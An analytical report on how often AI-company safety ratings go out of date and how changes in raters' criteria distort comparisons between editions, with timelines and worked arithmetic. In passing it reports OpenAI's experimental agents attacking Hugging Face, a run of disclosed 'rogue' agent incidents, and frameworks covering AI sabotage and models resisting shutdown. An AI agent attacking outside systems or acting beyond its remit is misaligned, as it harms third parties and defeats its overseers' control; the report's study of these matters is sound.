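Continuous updating also lets a rater correct mistakes immediately. It suits small organisations, which can start with the most important evidence and add the rest later. Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch so that readers could click on any company, category or cell to see what a score was based on. A design like this lets a rater replace one piece of evidence without changing the rest of the site.

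Updating one company's score may require reviewing the rest of the site anyway. Whenever Stelling and colleagues re-scored a framework that had changed during their assessment, they also checked the other companies' scores for consistency. They were right to, because if a new policy handles outside audits much better than any earlier one, a 75% that seemed fair last month may now seem too high.

Suppose that Halyard, the invented developer, revises its framework and the changes affect ten of SaferAI's 65 criteria. With twelve companies to keep consistent, an assessor has to look at 120 scores:

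10 criteria × 12 companies = 120

If every company made two revisions like this a year, the assessors would have to make 2,880 checks, compared with the 780 scores in a complete assessment. Most checks would take only a moment, but someone would have to remember how all twelve policies treat each subject. A fixed edition takes less work because the assessors make these comparisons once, after all the revisions have arrived.

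Someone also has to keep updating the ratings indefinitely, and a rating that depends on one person ends when that person moves on. When Stein-Perlman relaunched the scorecard in 2025, AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* promised much more material in June for the companion site on model tests and, tentatively, an extension to safeguards. Maintenance ended that September. Stein-Perlman's notice gives no reason, but according to an online profile, Stein-Perlman now does research on priorities for philanthropy, so a change of job may be part of the explanation.

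Annual reviews can also end. Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed AI safety organisations every year for six years and then stopped. The review took a lot of time, Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest, and large donors had come to dominate the field, which made a guide for small donors less useful.

An abandoned annual review misleads readers less than an abandoned live scorecard because its year shows that it is old. A live scorecard looks current as long as the site stays up, unless its owner posts a warning, as Stein-Perlman did. Anyone who promises continuous updates should at least date every score and say when somebody last checked it, even if nothing changed.

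### How much work an AI agent could save

Wan and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do some of the searching. For the six companies that had not submitted reports, the team searched company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. In parallel, it gave the same task, with the same limits on sources, to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. The team then compared the results for each indicator.

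On average, the agent found more relevant information than the humans on 13 of a company's 100 indicators and less on eight. It did better than the humans for five of the six companies and tied with them for Alibaba, where each found more on 16 indicators.

The agent was best at questions about how people use a model and what the developer's policies allow, where it found extra information for three to 14 indicators per company. It was weaker on questions about training data and computing power, where it improved on the humans for at most one indicator per company and missed as many as eight. Wan and colleagues suggest that answers about training require close reading of a few long documents, while answers about policies are scattered across many pages.

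The humans' main mistake was overlooking evidence. The agent also overlooked evidence, and it returned material that looked relevant but wasn't. Telling the difference often took an expert, so the team reviewed everything the agent found. Another good reason for a human to check its work is that the agent was built on Claude and was gathering evidence about Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

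Wan and colleagues think agents could dramatically reduce the cost of evaluation, since the human search took weeks of work. But fewer hours of work would not necessarily mean an earlier edition. The team searched in May and June, while seven other companies were still writing their own reports. Even if the agent had finished the search in an afternoon with no mistakes, the team would still have had to wait for those companies and do all of the scoring and correspondence.

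Agents would help continuous raters more, because these raters spend much of their effort checking for changes. A program can compare today's safety framework with yesterday's at almost no cost and send an assessor the sentences that differ. Anthropic has released much stronger models since Claude 4, so an agent would probably do better in the same test today. Assessors would still have to decide how a new sentence should affect the rating, and companies would need time to reply.

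### Stability and speed in credit ratings

Critics have long complained that credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to default on its debts, update their grades too slowly. Bond prices are a faster measure of that risk, because investors sell a company's bonds as soon as they begin to worry about it.

Richard Cantor and Christopher Mann, who worked at the rating agency Moody's, compared the two approaches in *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (2007). Ratings inferred from bond prices were better at identifying companies about to default, but they changed much more often and frequently changed back. Reversals are expensive for investors because a fund allowed to hold only highly rated bonds has to sell after a downgrade and may have to buy the same bonds back at a higher price when the rating recovers.

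For *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004), Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken built statistical models that predicted a company's credit rating from its financial figures, then looked at when the agencies changed their actual ratings. The ratings were stable partly because the agencies focused on long-term risk, but more because they were reluctant to change a rating. They tended to act only when the gap between the current rating and the predicted one had passed a threshold, and then they closed only part of the gap.

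Suppose an AI safety rater had the same habit, ignoring any gap of five points or less between the published score and the score the evidence supports, and closing half of any larger gap. A developer called Halyard has a score of 60. New evidence suggests that it deserves 56, so the rater does nothing. Worse evidence then suggests 48, and the rater closes half of the 12-point gap by lowering the score to 54. The rater has avoided one small change that might have been a mistake, but the published score is still six points too high.

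Agencies reduce this problem with watchlists. After an important event such as a merger, an agency can announce that it is reviewing a rating and say which way the rating may go. It usually aims to decide within about 90 days. The announcement warns investors right away and gives analysts time to do their work.

European Union law combines all three schedules for credit ratings. Agencies must monitor their ratings continuously and review each one at least once a year, or at least every six months for ratings of governments. They must also review a rating when a material change could affect it. For governments, they must publish the dates of their ratings in advance and explain any departure from them. Before publishing a rating, an agency must give the borrower at least a full working day to point out factual errors, compared with the week the FMTI allows.

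AI raters can copy these procedures more safely than they can copy the agencies' caution. A company's finances rise and fall with the economy, so an agency that waits may find the trouble has passed. But a developer weakens its safety framework by choice, and the weaker text stays in force until the developer replaces it, so waiting achieves little. The 138 disagreements in the FMTI suggest that much of the instability in AI ratings comes from the raters themselves, which a second scorer addresses better than a delay does.

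Credit researchers can also count defaults, so Cantor and Mann could check which ratings had predicted them. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so nobody can calculate how much accuracy an AI safety grade loses by staying the same for six months. The main benefit of stability hardly applies yet, because few if any investors have to sell anything when FLI lowers a grade. The credit rating agencies can also pay analysts to follow each company because they charge for their ratings, and most of that money comes from the borrowers. A nonprofit that charged developers for their grades would have a serious conflict of interest.

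### Re-rating after set events

A rater can avoid much of the work of continuous updating by deciding in advance which events justify reassessing a company. It can then leave a company's grade alone while little is happening and focus on the companies that have changed.

xAI's conduct in the summer of 2025 shows why this can work better than a calendar. Its draft safety framework contained specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the limits in the draft, as Stelling and colleagues point out. In August, xAI published the final framework without those limits. A rater who reviewed each new framework as it appeared would have compared the two versions while Grok 4 was still new. One who first looked in December, and read only the policy then in force, would have found no limit for Grok 4 to exceed.

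The list of events has to be short, or the rater will be back to continuous updating. A new model should count only if it is clearly more capable than the developer's last one. An incident could reasonably count once the company or a public authority has confirmed the basic facts. The attack on Hugging Face would have qualified in July, when OpenAI disclosed its role. That was too late for it to be included in the evidence for FLI's summer edition.

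Updating grades between full reviews only in response to scandals would be unfair. Bad news tends to come as discrete events, while improvements are often gradual, so grades would drift downwards. The rater should therefore also update for good events, such as a first independent audit or a stronger safety framework. Giving companies credit for prompt disclosure would also reduce, though probably not remove, the penalty for reporting their own incidents.

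Slow decline is harder to detect. A company might let its safety team shrink by one or two people a month for a year without doing anything on the list. Only a regular review would catch this, which is presumably why the European rules for credit ratings require one even when nothing seems to have happened.

The best arrangement is probably a full edition once or twice a year, with a watchlist in between. On the day of a listed event, the rater would add a dated note beside the company's grade, saying what had happened and which domains it might affect. Writing the note would take about an hour. The rater would change the grade only after a second scorer had checked the change and the company had been given a week to respond. In xAI's case, readers would have seen a warning beside the D in January, even if the downgrade to F had taken until February.

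### Review dates set by law

Lawmakers have begun to set timetables for developers, so raters don't have to define all of these events themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The justification may be more useful than the deadline. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, which they note makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. A developer can still decide, at least at first, that a change is too small to be material, but a rater that keeps its own copies of every framework can check that judgement.

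The European Union's code of practice has a similar schedule. A developer that signs the safety chapter must assess its framework at least every 12 months after putting a covered model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed. Every update needs a version number, a date and a record of what changed and why. The developer has five business days to give the EU's AI Office the full text, but the public may see only a summary.

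| Rules | Longest gap between reviews | What else calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 53, for safety frameworks | One year | A material change, which the developer must publish and justify within 30 days |
| EU code of practice, for safety frameworks | 12 months | Reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that the developer follows it |
| EU rules on credit ratings of companies | One year | A material change that could affect the rating |
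| EU rules on credit ratings of governments | Six months | A material change that could affect the rating |

Both sets of AI rules have much shorter deadlines for serious incidents. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European deadlines for a first report range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But these reports go to officials. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, which will be too late and too vague for re-rating a particular company. Raters will still have to rely on journalists, victims and the developers' own announcements.

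FLI gives its reviewers the relevant parts of the American and European rules as background for grading. It could also use the rules to choose its publication dates. Any framework in force when Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 is due for its first annual review by about January 2027. If FLI publishes a winter edition in December, it will miss any changes that developers make at the end of that review. An edition in February or March could include them.

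## How quickly published grades go out of date

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its winter edition on 8 November 2025. Before it published the grades in December, four of the eight companies it was grading had released new models: Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. FLI warned readers about this in a note, but anyone who saw only the grades would have missed it.

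The FMTI had a longer delay. Wan and colleagues chose their models around May 2025 and published in December, by which time Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all had successors. A delay like this doesn't always matter. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, so a grade given to its flagship in May 2025 would have stayed current for eleven months.

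Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy on 24 February 2026, after SaferAI had scored it but before Stelling and colleagues had finished writing their paper. The highest score in the paper therefore belongs to a policy that Anthropic had already withdrawn.

The table lists the ratings alongside the releases and framework revisions of the five developers that all the main raters cover. The version dates come mostly from Google DeepMind's list and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

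| Date | Ratings | Safety frameworks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | Google DeepMind 2.0 (4th); xAI's draft | |
| March–April 2025 | | Anthropic 2.1 (31 March); OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework (15 April) | Llama 4 |
| May 2025 | FMTI chooses its models | Anthropic 2.2 (14th) | |
| July 2025 | FLI's summer edition | | Grok 4 |
| August–September 2025 | | xAI's final version (August); Google DeepMind 3.0 (22 September) | |
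| November 2025 | FLI's evidence cutoff (8th) | | GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all after the cutoff |
| December 2025 | FLI's winter edition; FMTI | Anthropic's separate compliance framework | |
| February 2026 | SaferAI has finished scoring | Anthropic 3.0 (24th) | |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic 3.1 (2nd); Meta's new framework (8th); Google DeepMind 3.1 (17th); Anthropic 3.2 (29th) | Muse Spark (8th) |
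| May 2026 | | Anthropic 3.3 (26th); OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (28th) | |
| June 2026 | FLI's evidence cutoff (3rd) | | Fable 5; GPT-5.6 preview |
| July 2026 | FLI's summer edition; SaferAI's update | Anthropic 3.4 (8th) | Muse Spark 1.1 (9th); GPT-5.6 |
| September 2026 | | | GPT-6 Astra |

### What FLI's July 2026 grades could not count

FLI's July grades are the latest that a reader can consult, and the evidence behind them is now six months old. Since 3 June:

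- Meta has released Muse Spark 1.1, which it claims is more capable than earlier OpenAI, Anthropic and Google products, according to Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.
- OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.
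- Anthropic published its August Risk Report, in which it covered Model 2 and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment.
- OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it sets out five values and retires much of the detailed guidance on style.
- Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

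Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June, so some may have happened before FLI's cutoff. FLI could not have counted those, because OpenAI had not yet published them. More frequent editions would not solve this problem, since a rater who works from public evidence has to wait for the company to disclose what happened.

The six-week training delay bears directly on a criticism from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) reviewers. In the July edition, FLI recommended that Anthropic reverse its retreat from promising to pause. The delay is the sort of conduct that people wanted the promise to produce, though it does not restore the promise. The effect of OpenAI's new Model Spec on its grade is harder to predict. One FLI indicator covers whether a developer publishes a detailed, current account of how its models should behave, and reviewers might reward OpenAI for the new Spec's explanations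 or mark it down for the lost detail.

FLI's report could confuse readers about what the grades include. In the introduction, FLI describes how Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days. By then the reviewers already had their evidence. They may well have followed the news while grading, but the material FLI collected for them included nothing about the suspension.

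### What xAI and Google DeepMind changed

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the assessors could judge both versions by the same criteria. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards. In the final version that August, xAI said only that it may give such specialists unredacted copies of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside checks on its safeguards and evaluations, external audit, escalation procedures and sharing information.

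They found five changes that cost Google DeepMind points when it moved from version 2.0 to 3.0:

- It used to list the evidence it would monitor after a release, such as attempted misuse and further testing. It now refers only to "post-market monitoring".
- It used to promise that it would update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. It now says that it may.
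- It made several danger thresholds vaguer. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but the new one mentions only "historical rates".
- It can now defend a release by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.
- It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

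Stelling and colleagues do not give the scores before and after, so readers can't tell how much these changes mattered. Two of the five changes lowered Google DeepMind's score for stating in words how much risk it will accept. Based on that criterion's weight, a fall of 50 percentage points there would lower the overall score by only roughly 1.2 points, but that is more than the one point that separates Google DeepMind from Meta.

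The list also contains only the passages that got weaker. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Version 3.0 covered harmful manipulation, the risk that someone uses a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. It lost points for monitoring its safeguards but kept the highest score of the twelve companies on that criterion, 75%. Version 3.0 gave Google DeepMind more freedom to change its mind, but SaferAI's tables don't show whether the framework as a whole got worse.

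The next revision strengthened the framework. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now starts assessing some risks before they become critical. It also commits to better security against insiders and well-funded groups other than governments.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was described in its own text as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which many people understood as a promise to pause if necessary. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that language and separated the safeguards it will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The second group includes security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models.

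GovAI lists other changes. The new policy sets out safeguards for only the next level of capability, while the old one covered the next two. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and added sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets. In return, it committed to publishing Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it will publicly grade its own progress.

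Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. The first is that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. The second reason is that governments have been slow to act on AI safety. The third is that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says it is "currently not possible" to stop the most capable state hackers.

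Anthropic's underlying argument is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but a footnote in the old policy already contained an escape clause for such cases, so Anthropic's obligations, strictly read, changed less than it seemed. GovAI explains that the larger change was to the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

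GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise that Anthropic would not follow. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. The rewrite would therefore have made a grade for Anthropic's promises about future models out of date, but not a grade for how well it protects its current models.

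SaferAI scores developers on their promises, but a policy of halting development is worth at most 3.25 points out of 100. If version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy earned half of those points and version 3.0 earned none, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points. It would then fall behind OpenAI, which scored one point lower, unless its new Risk Reports earned it points elsewhere.

### Whether FLI's grades moved

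FLI's grades for safety frameworks allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because several companies changed their frameworks between the winter and summer cutoffs.

| Company | Changes between the cutoffs | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compliance framework added; versions 3.0 to 3.3 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework added | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1 | C+ | C |
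| Meta | New framework | D+ | C- |
| xAI | No dated revision known | D+ | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework to revise | F | D- |

Meta's higher grade makes sense because the company published a framework that its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "significantly updated and more rigorous." The other grade changes in the table are harder to explain by framework revisions. Anthropic's grade rose after it rewrote its framework, even though FLI told it to reverse part of the rewrite, and Google DeepMind's fell after it strengthened its framework. Alibaba Cloud's grade changed as much as any other company's, although it had no framework in either edition.

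No company's grade changed by more than one step, and two of the eight reviewers had left and one had joined, so these changes may mean very little. FLI's letter grades seem too coarse to register most revisions. A new grade would often be the same as the old one or close to it, so an old grade is less misleading than its age suggests. SaferAI's percentages are more sensitive, so they go out of date sooner.

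### How often a grade describes an old text

We can roughly estimate how often someone who looks up a framework grade will find a grade for a version that the company has since replaced. Suppose that a company revises its framework twice a year on average, at random times, and that the rater publishes one month after its evidence cutoff.

If revisions happen at random, on average twice a year, the chance of going *t* years without one is e^(−2*t*). That chance is 85% for one month and 37% for six months.

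A half-yearly grade is based on evidence that is one month old on the day of publication and seven months old when the next edition replaces it. Averaging the chance of no revision over those six months gives the share of the time that the grade describes the current text:

(e^(−1/6) − e^(−7/6)) ÷ 1 = 0.846 − 0.311 = 0.535

The company averages one-sixth of a revision per month, or seven-sixths in seven months, which gives the two exponents. The divisor is the number of revisions expected while the grade is on display. The grade is current about 54% of the time and describes an old text the other 46%.

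For a yearly grade, the evidence is 13 months old by the end and the company makes two revisions, on average, while the grade is on display:

(e^(−1/6) − e^(−13/6)) ÷ 2 = (0.846 − 0.115) ÷ 2 = 0.366

A yearly grade describes an outdated text about 63% of the time, and a half-yearly grade does so 46% of the time. Publishing every three months would reduce this to 33%, but a half-yearly rater could reach 37% by publishing on the day it stopped collecting evidence. Speeding up the last month of work may be easier than producing twice as many editions, although the rater also needs that month to check its scores.

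These figures depend heavily on how often companies revise their frameworks. From January 2025 to June 2026, the five developers in the timeline made 12 known revisions to existing frameworks, or about 1.6 per company per year. Anthropic made six of these, a rate of four a year, and the other four companies averaged one a year. The count excludes the two new compliance documents; OpenAI (2026), for example, says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

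| Revisions a year | Half-yearly grade describes an old text | Yearly grade describes an old text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 42% |
| 2 | 46% | 63% |
| 4 | 69% | 82% |

The calculation also assumes that each revision is independent of the others and of the rater's calendar, which is not quite true. Anthropic published versions 3.0 to 3.3 within 13 weeks. Version 3.0 replaced the text that raters had graded, so the next three versions could not make the grade any more out of date. When revisions are bunched like this, the calculation overstates how quickly grades go out of date. Google DeepMind's revisions have come at fairly even intervals of seven to nine months, which makes the calculation slightly understate how quickly its grades go out of date.

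FLI's winter edition, the latest available from December 2025 to the end of June 2026, provides a check. Anthropic's framework grade described an old version for about 60% of that time. The figure was 40% for Meta, 35% for Google DeepMind, and zero for OpenAI. It was also zero for xAI if the company's August 2025 text stayed in force. The average is 27%, far below 46% and close to the result for one revision a year.

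Comparisons between companies go out of date much faster, because a revision to any one company's framework makes the comparison outdated. If each framework is revised twice a year, the chance that all five are still current is 43% on the day a rating comes out and less than 4% three months later. If each is revised once a year, the chances are 66% and 19%. Even at the lower rate, someone who consults a half-yearly ranking midway between editions will usually be relying on an outdated version of at least one framework.

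### Material and trivial revisions

Some policy revisions are too minor to make a grade out of date. On 21 July 2026 ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The update only replaced a reference to one OpenAI article with a reference to a newer one. ConductAtlas sensibly marked the change as low severity, but a rater that counted every new version would have treated the grade as out of date.

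OpenAI made material changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. After the revision, it could release a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Stelling and colleagues note that the revision also dropped an earlier version's description of a dedicated effort to look for new kinds of risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus with stronger requirements.

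A company's own description of a change is a poor guide to whether it is material. Anthropic called version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy a "minor revision" because it amended one footnote. But the amendment meant that Anthropic's stricter security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, and the company first applied that standard the same month. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That may be right, but anyone rating security commitments would still have to reconsider the score. Anthropic also described the changes in version 2.1 as "minor updates", though that version dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level in advance.

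A better test is whether the new wording would change the rater's answer on any indicator. The replaced link would change none, the footnote might change one or two, and version 3.0 would change many. After each revision, the rater could check the affected indicators and publish the date and result, even if no score changed.

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, or about 2.9 times a year. Excluding the three revisions that it described as minor or mostly clarifications lowers the rate to 1.8. Two of those three, versions 2.1 and 2.2, should probably count, which raises the rate to 2.5. It is therefore reasonable to assume two material revisions a year for Anthropic, but that is probably too high for the other four companies.

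## Comparing editions when the criteria change

Raters also revise their criteria, and the resulting change in scores can be mistaken for a change in the companies. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported that AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 on the latest FMTI, a significant decline from the previous edition. The average in May 2024 had been 58. Between the two editions, Wan and colleagues had written 55 new indicators and revised another 36, so only nine of the 100 stayed the same. They had also scored a different group of companies.

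Some companies did become more secretive, but about 11 points of the 17-point drop come from the change in which companies were rated. Nobody knows how much of the rest comes from harder questions.

### Keeping the questions or changing them

If a rater asks the same questions every time, a company's score should change only when the company does. Fixed questions also help companies plan, since one that spends a year writing a whistleblowing policy can reasonably expect to be asked about it when the policy is done. They also protect the rater from the suspicion that it picked new questions to get the result it wanted. SaferAI now keeps its method fixed, but it changed its scope after 2024, so its first ratings belong to a separate series.

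Old questions can become too easy or miss the point. The 2024 FMTI gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues thought that some of these answers, such as "text generation", were of no use to readers, so they now ask which capabilities the company specifically trained for in the later stages of development. They also added questions on subjects that have become more important since 2023, including artificial training data and the protocols that let AI agents work with other software.

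Raters sometimes have to change their criteria. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dropped two indicators from its December 2025 edition because they relied on one-off tests by Cisco and the UK's AI Safety Institute that FLI could not repeat on newer models.

New criteria aren't always stricter. The FMTI used to cover every source of training data and now covers the five largest. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does. IBM's score rose by 31 points under the new indicators.

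Wan and colleagues had good reasons to revise their questions after using the same ones in two editions. But once the questions had changed, subtracting one edition's average from another's was a mistake.

### Where the 17 points went

The simplest correction is a matched comparison, which includes only the companies in both editions. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 developers. Wan and colleagues scored 13, and nine companies appear in both.

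| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | FMTI team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | FMTI team |
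| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

(Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but their overall average of 40.69 is only possible with 46 and 31.)

The nine companies rated in both years lost 6.1 points on average, about a third of the overall fall. The other 11.1 points come from companies entering and leaving the index. The five that left had averaged 62.6 in 2024, and the four that joined averaged 21.5 in 2025.

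| Source of the fall | Points |
|---|---|
| Five developers left the index | 2.6 |
| Four companies joined it | 8.5 |
| Lower scores for Anthropic and Mistral | 4.7 |
| Net change at the other seven companies | 1.4 |
| Total | 17.2 |

The newcomers lowered the average so much partly because the team changed its rule for including companies. In 2024 it scored only developers that submitted a report. It invited xAI, which did not submit one and so received no score. In 2025 the team scored six companies that had not submitted reports, including xAI. The new rule is better, since a secretive company can no longer avoid a bad score by not taking part. But under the old rule the 2025 average would have been 54.1, only 3.8 points below the 2024 figure.

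Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that write their own reports have an advantage, because they can disclose things that no researcher could find. The seven that did so in 2025 averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six.

The missing reports probably don't explain that whole gap. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that researchers can check without a company's help, such as whether the company has released its model's weights. Companies with their own reports scored 4.6 out of six, and the others scored 3.5, or about 76% as much. If the same ratio held for all 100 indicators, the six companies without reports would have averaged about 41 had they written them. The missing reports would then account for about 16 of the 29 points between the groups, and greater secrecy for the other 13. Six easy indicators are a weak basis for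 this estimate, but both causes seem to matter.

Among the seven companies that wrote reports in both years, the average fell by only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1, because large gains at IBM and Writer partly offset losses at the other five. The median change was a six-point fall, both for these seven companies and for all nine.

### Harder questions and withdrawn information

A matched comparison removes the effect of different companies but not of different questions. The nine matched companies earned 89% of the available points for disclosing their models' capabilities in 2024, but only 44% in 2025. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index still published test results, but two of the four new indicators on capabilities were much harder to meet. One required the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests, which only AI21 Labs and IBM provided. The other required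 a company to disclose how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which no company did.

On other subjects, companies really did disclose less:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024, and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training. It gave none of these for its 2025 flagship.
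- Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2. It published no such list for Llama 4, and no technical report either.
- Mistral's flagship in 2024 was an open model that anyone could download, but its 2025 flagship was closed.

Each of these changes came with a new flagship model. The companies said less about their new models than they had about their old ones, but they did not retract their earlier statements.

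A company can also disclose less without its score changing. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it said it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. The second answer is vaguer, but it did not change the company's score.

Wan and colleagues describe the cleanest test, which is to compare the same companies on the nine indicators that never changed. They report the results as examples rather than as a score. A nine-question score would be rough, since one changed answer would move a company's score by 11 percentage points, but it would still have been a better headline figure than the drop from 58 to 40.

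Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index, says on its summary page that the indicators changed for the first time and that the average fell by 17 points, but it does not connect the two. Wan and colleagues are more careful in their paper. They list four possible causes of the fall, including different indicators and different companies, and show the nine matched companies separately. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* also charts the scores company by company.

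### The same questions with a different method

Keeping the same questions isn't enough to make editions comparable. The 2023 and 2024 editions of Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding a point, yet the average score rose from 37 to 58. A change in which companies were rated does not explain the rise. According to the 2024 edition, all eight developers rated in both years improved, by 19 points on average.

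The researchers changed how they obtained the answers, from searching the internet in 2023 to asking the companies in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that information the companies disclosed for the first time during the process added 14.2 points to the 2024 average. Without it, the average would have been about 44, seven points above the 2023 figure.

AI21 Labs gained 50 points, the largest increase, although the researchers assessed the same model both times. Its score rose because the company answered questions about that model and, in the process, published its first model card for it.

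These points are legitimate on an index of openness because the companies' answers became public. But they show that companies will disclose more when researchers ask, not that they have become more open unprompted. Half as many companies agreed to answer in 2025, so some of the gains were bound to disappear. The rise to 58 therefore needed almost as much explanation as the fall to 40.

### FLI's four editions

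FLI has changed its criteria less abruptly, but it has never published two editions with the same indicators, companies and reviewers.

| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 6 | 7 |
| July 2025 | 33 | 7 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 37 | 9 | 7 |

The first revision was the largest, so the December 2024 grades are the hardest to compare with later ones. In December 2025, FLI replaced the two one-off tests with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments. One records whether a company has endorsed FLI's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could therefore lose credit in the December edition for not endorsing a statement published after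 the July edition.

For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute changed its panel slightly, added the indicators on safety incidents and military use, and included Mistral for the first time. The average score fell from 1.56 to 1.27 on its grade-point scale. The average for the eight companies in both editions fell only to 1.39, so adding Mistral accounts for a little over 40% of the drop.

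Arrows in FLI's results table show which companies' grades have risen or fallen since December. OpenAI and xAI both have downward arrows, but OpenAI's fall from C+ to C otherwise has little in common with xAI's fall from D to F.

### OpenAI's C and xAI's F

OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. A C+ starts at 2.3, so a loss of 0.03 was enough to lower the letter. Suppose that five reviewers grade each of the six domains, which makes 30 grades for each company. If one reviewer lowers one grade by a single step, such as from B to B-, the overall score falls by 0.01:

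0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.01

Three such changes would explain OpenAI's whole decline, so the new letter says nothing useful about whether OpenAI became less safe.

xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, which is much too large a change to dismiss this way. The new indicators can't explain much of it. Both belong to the current harms domain, where xAI already had an F in December. An F covers scores below 0.7, so even a fall from the top of that range to zero would have lowered the overall score by only about 0.12. For the same reason, the scandal over Grok's sexualised images can have had little direct effect on the overall grade, unless reviewers also counted it in other domains.

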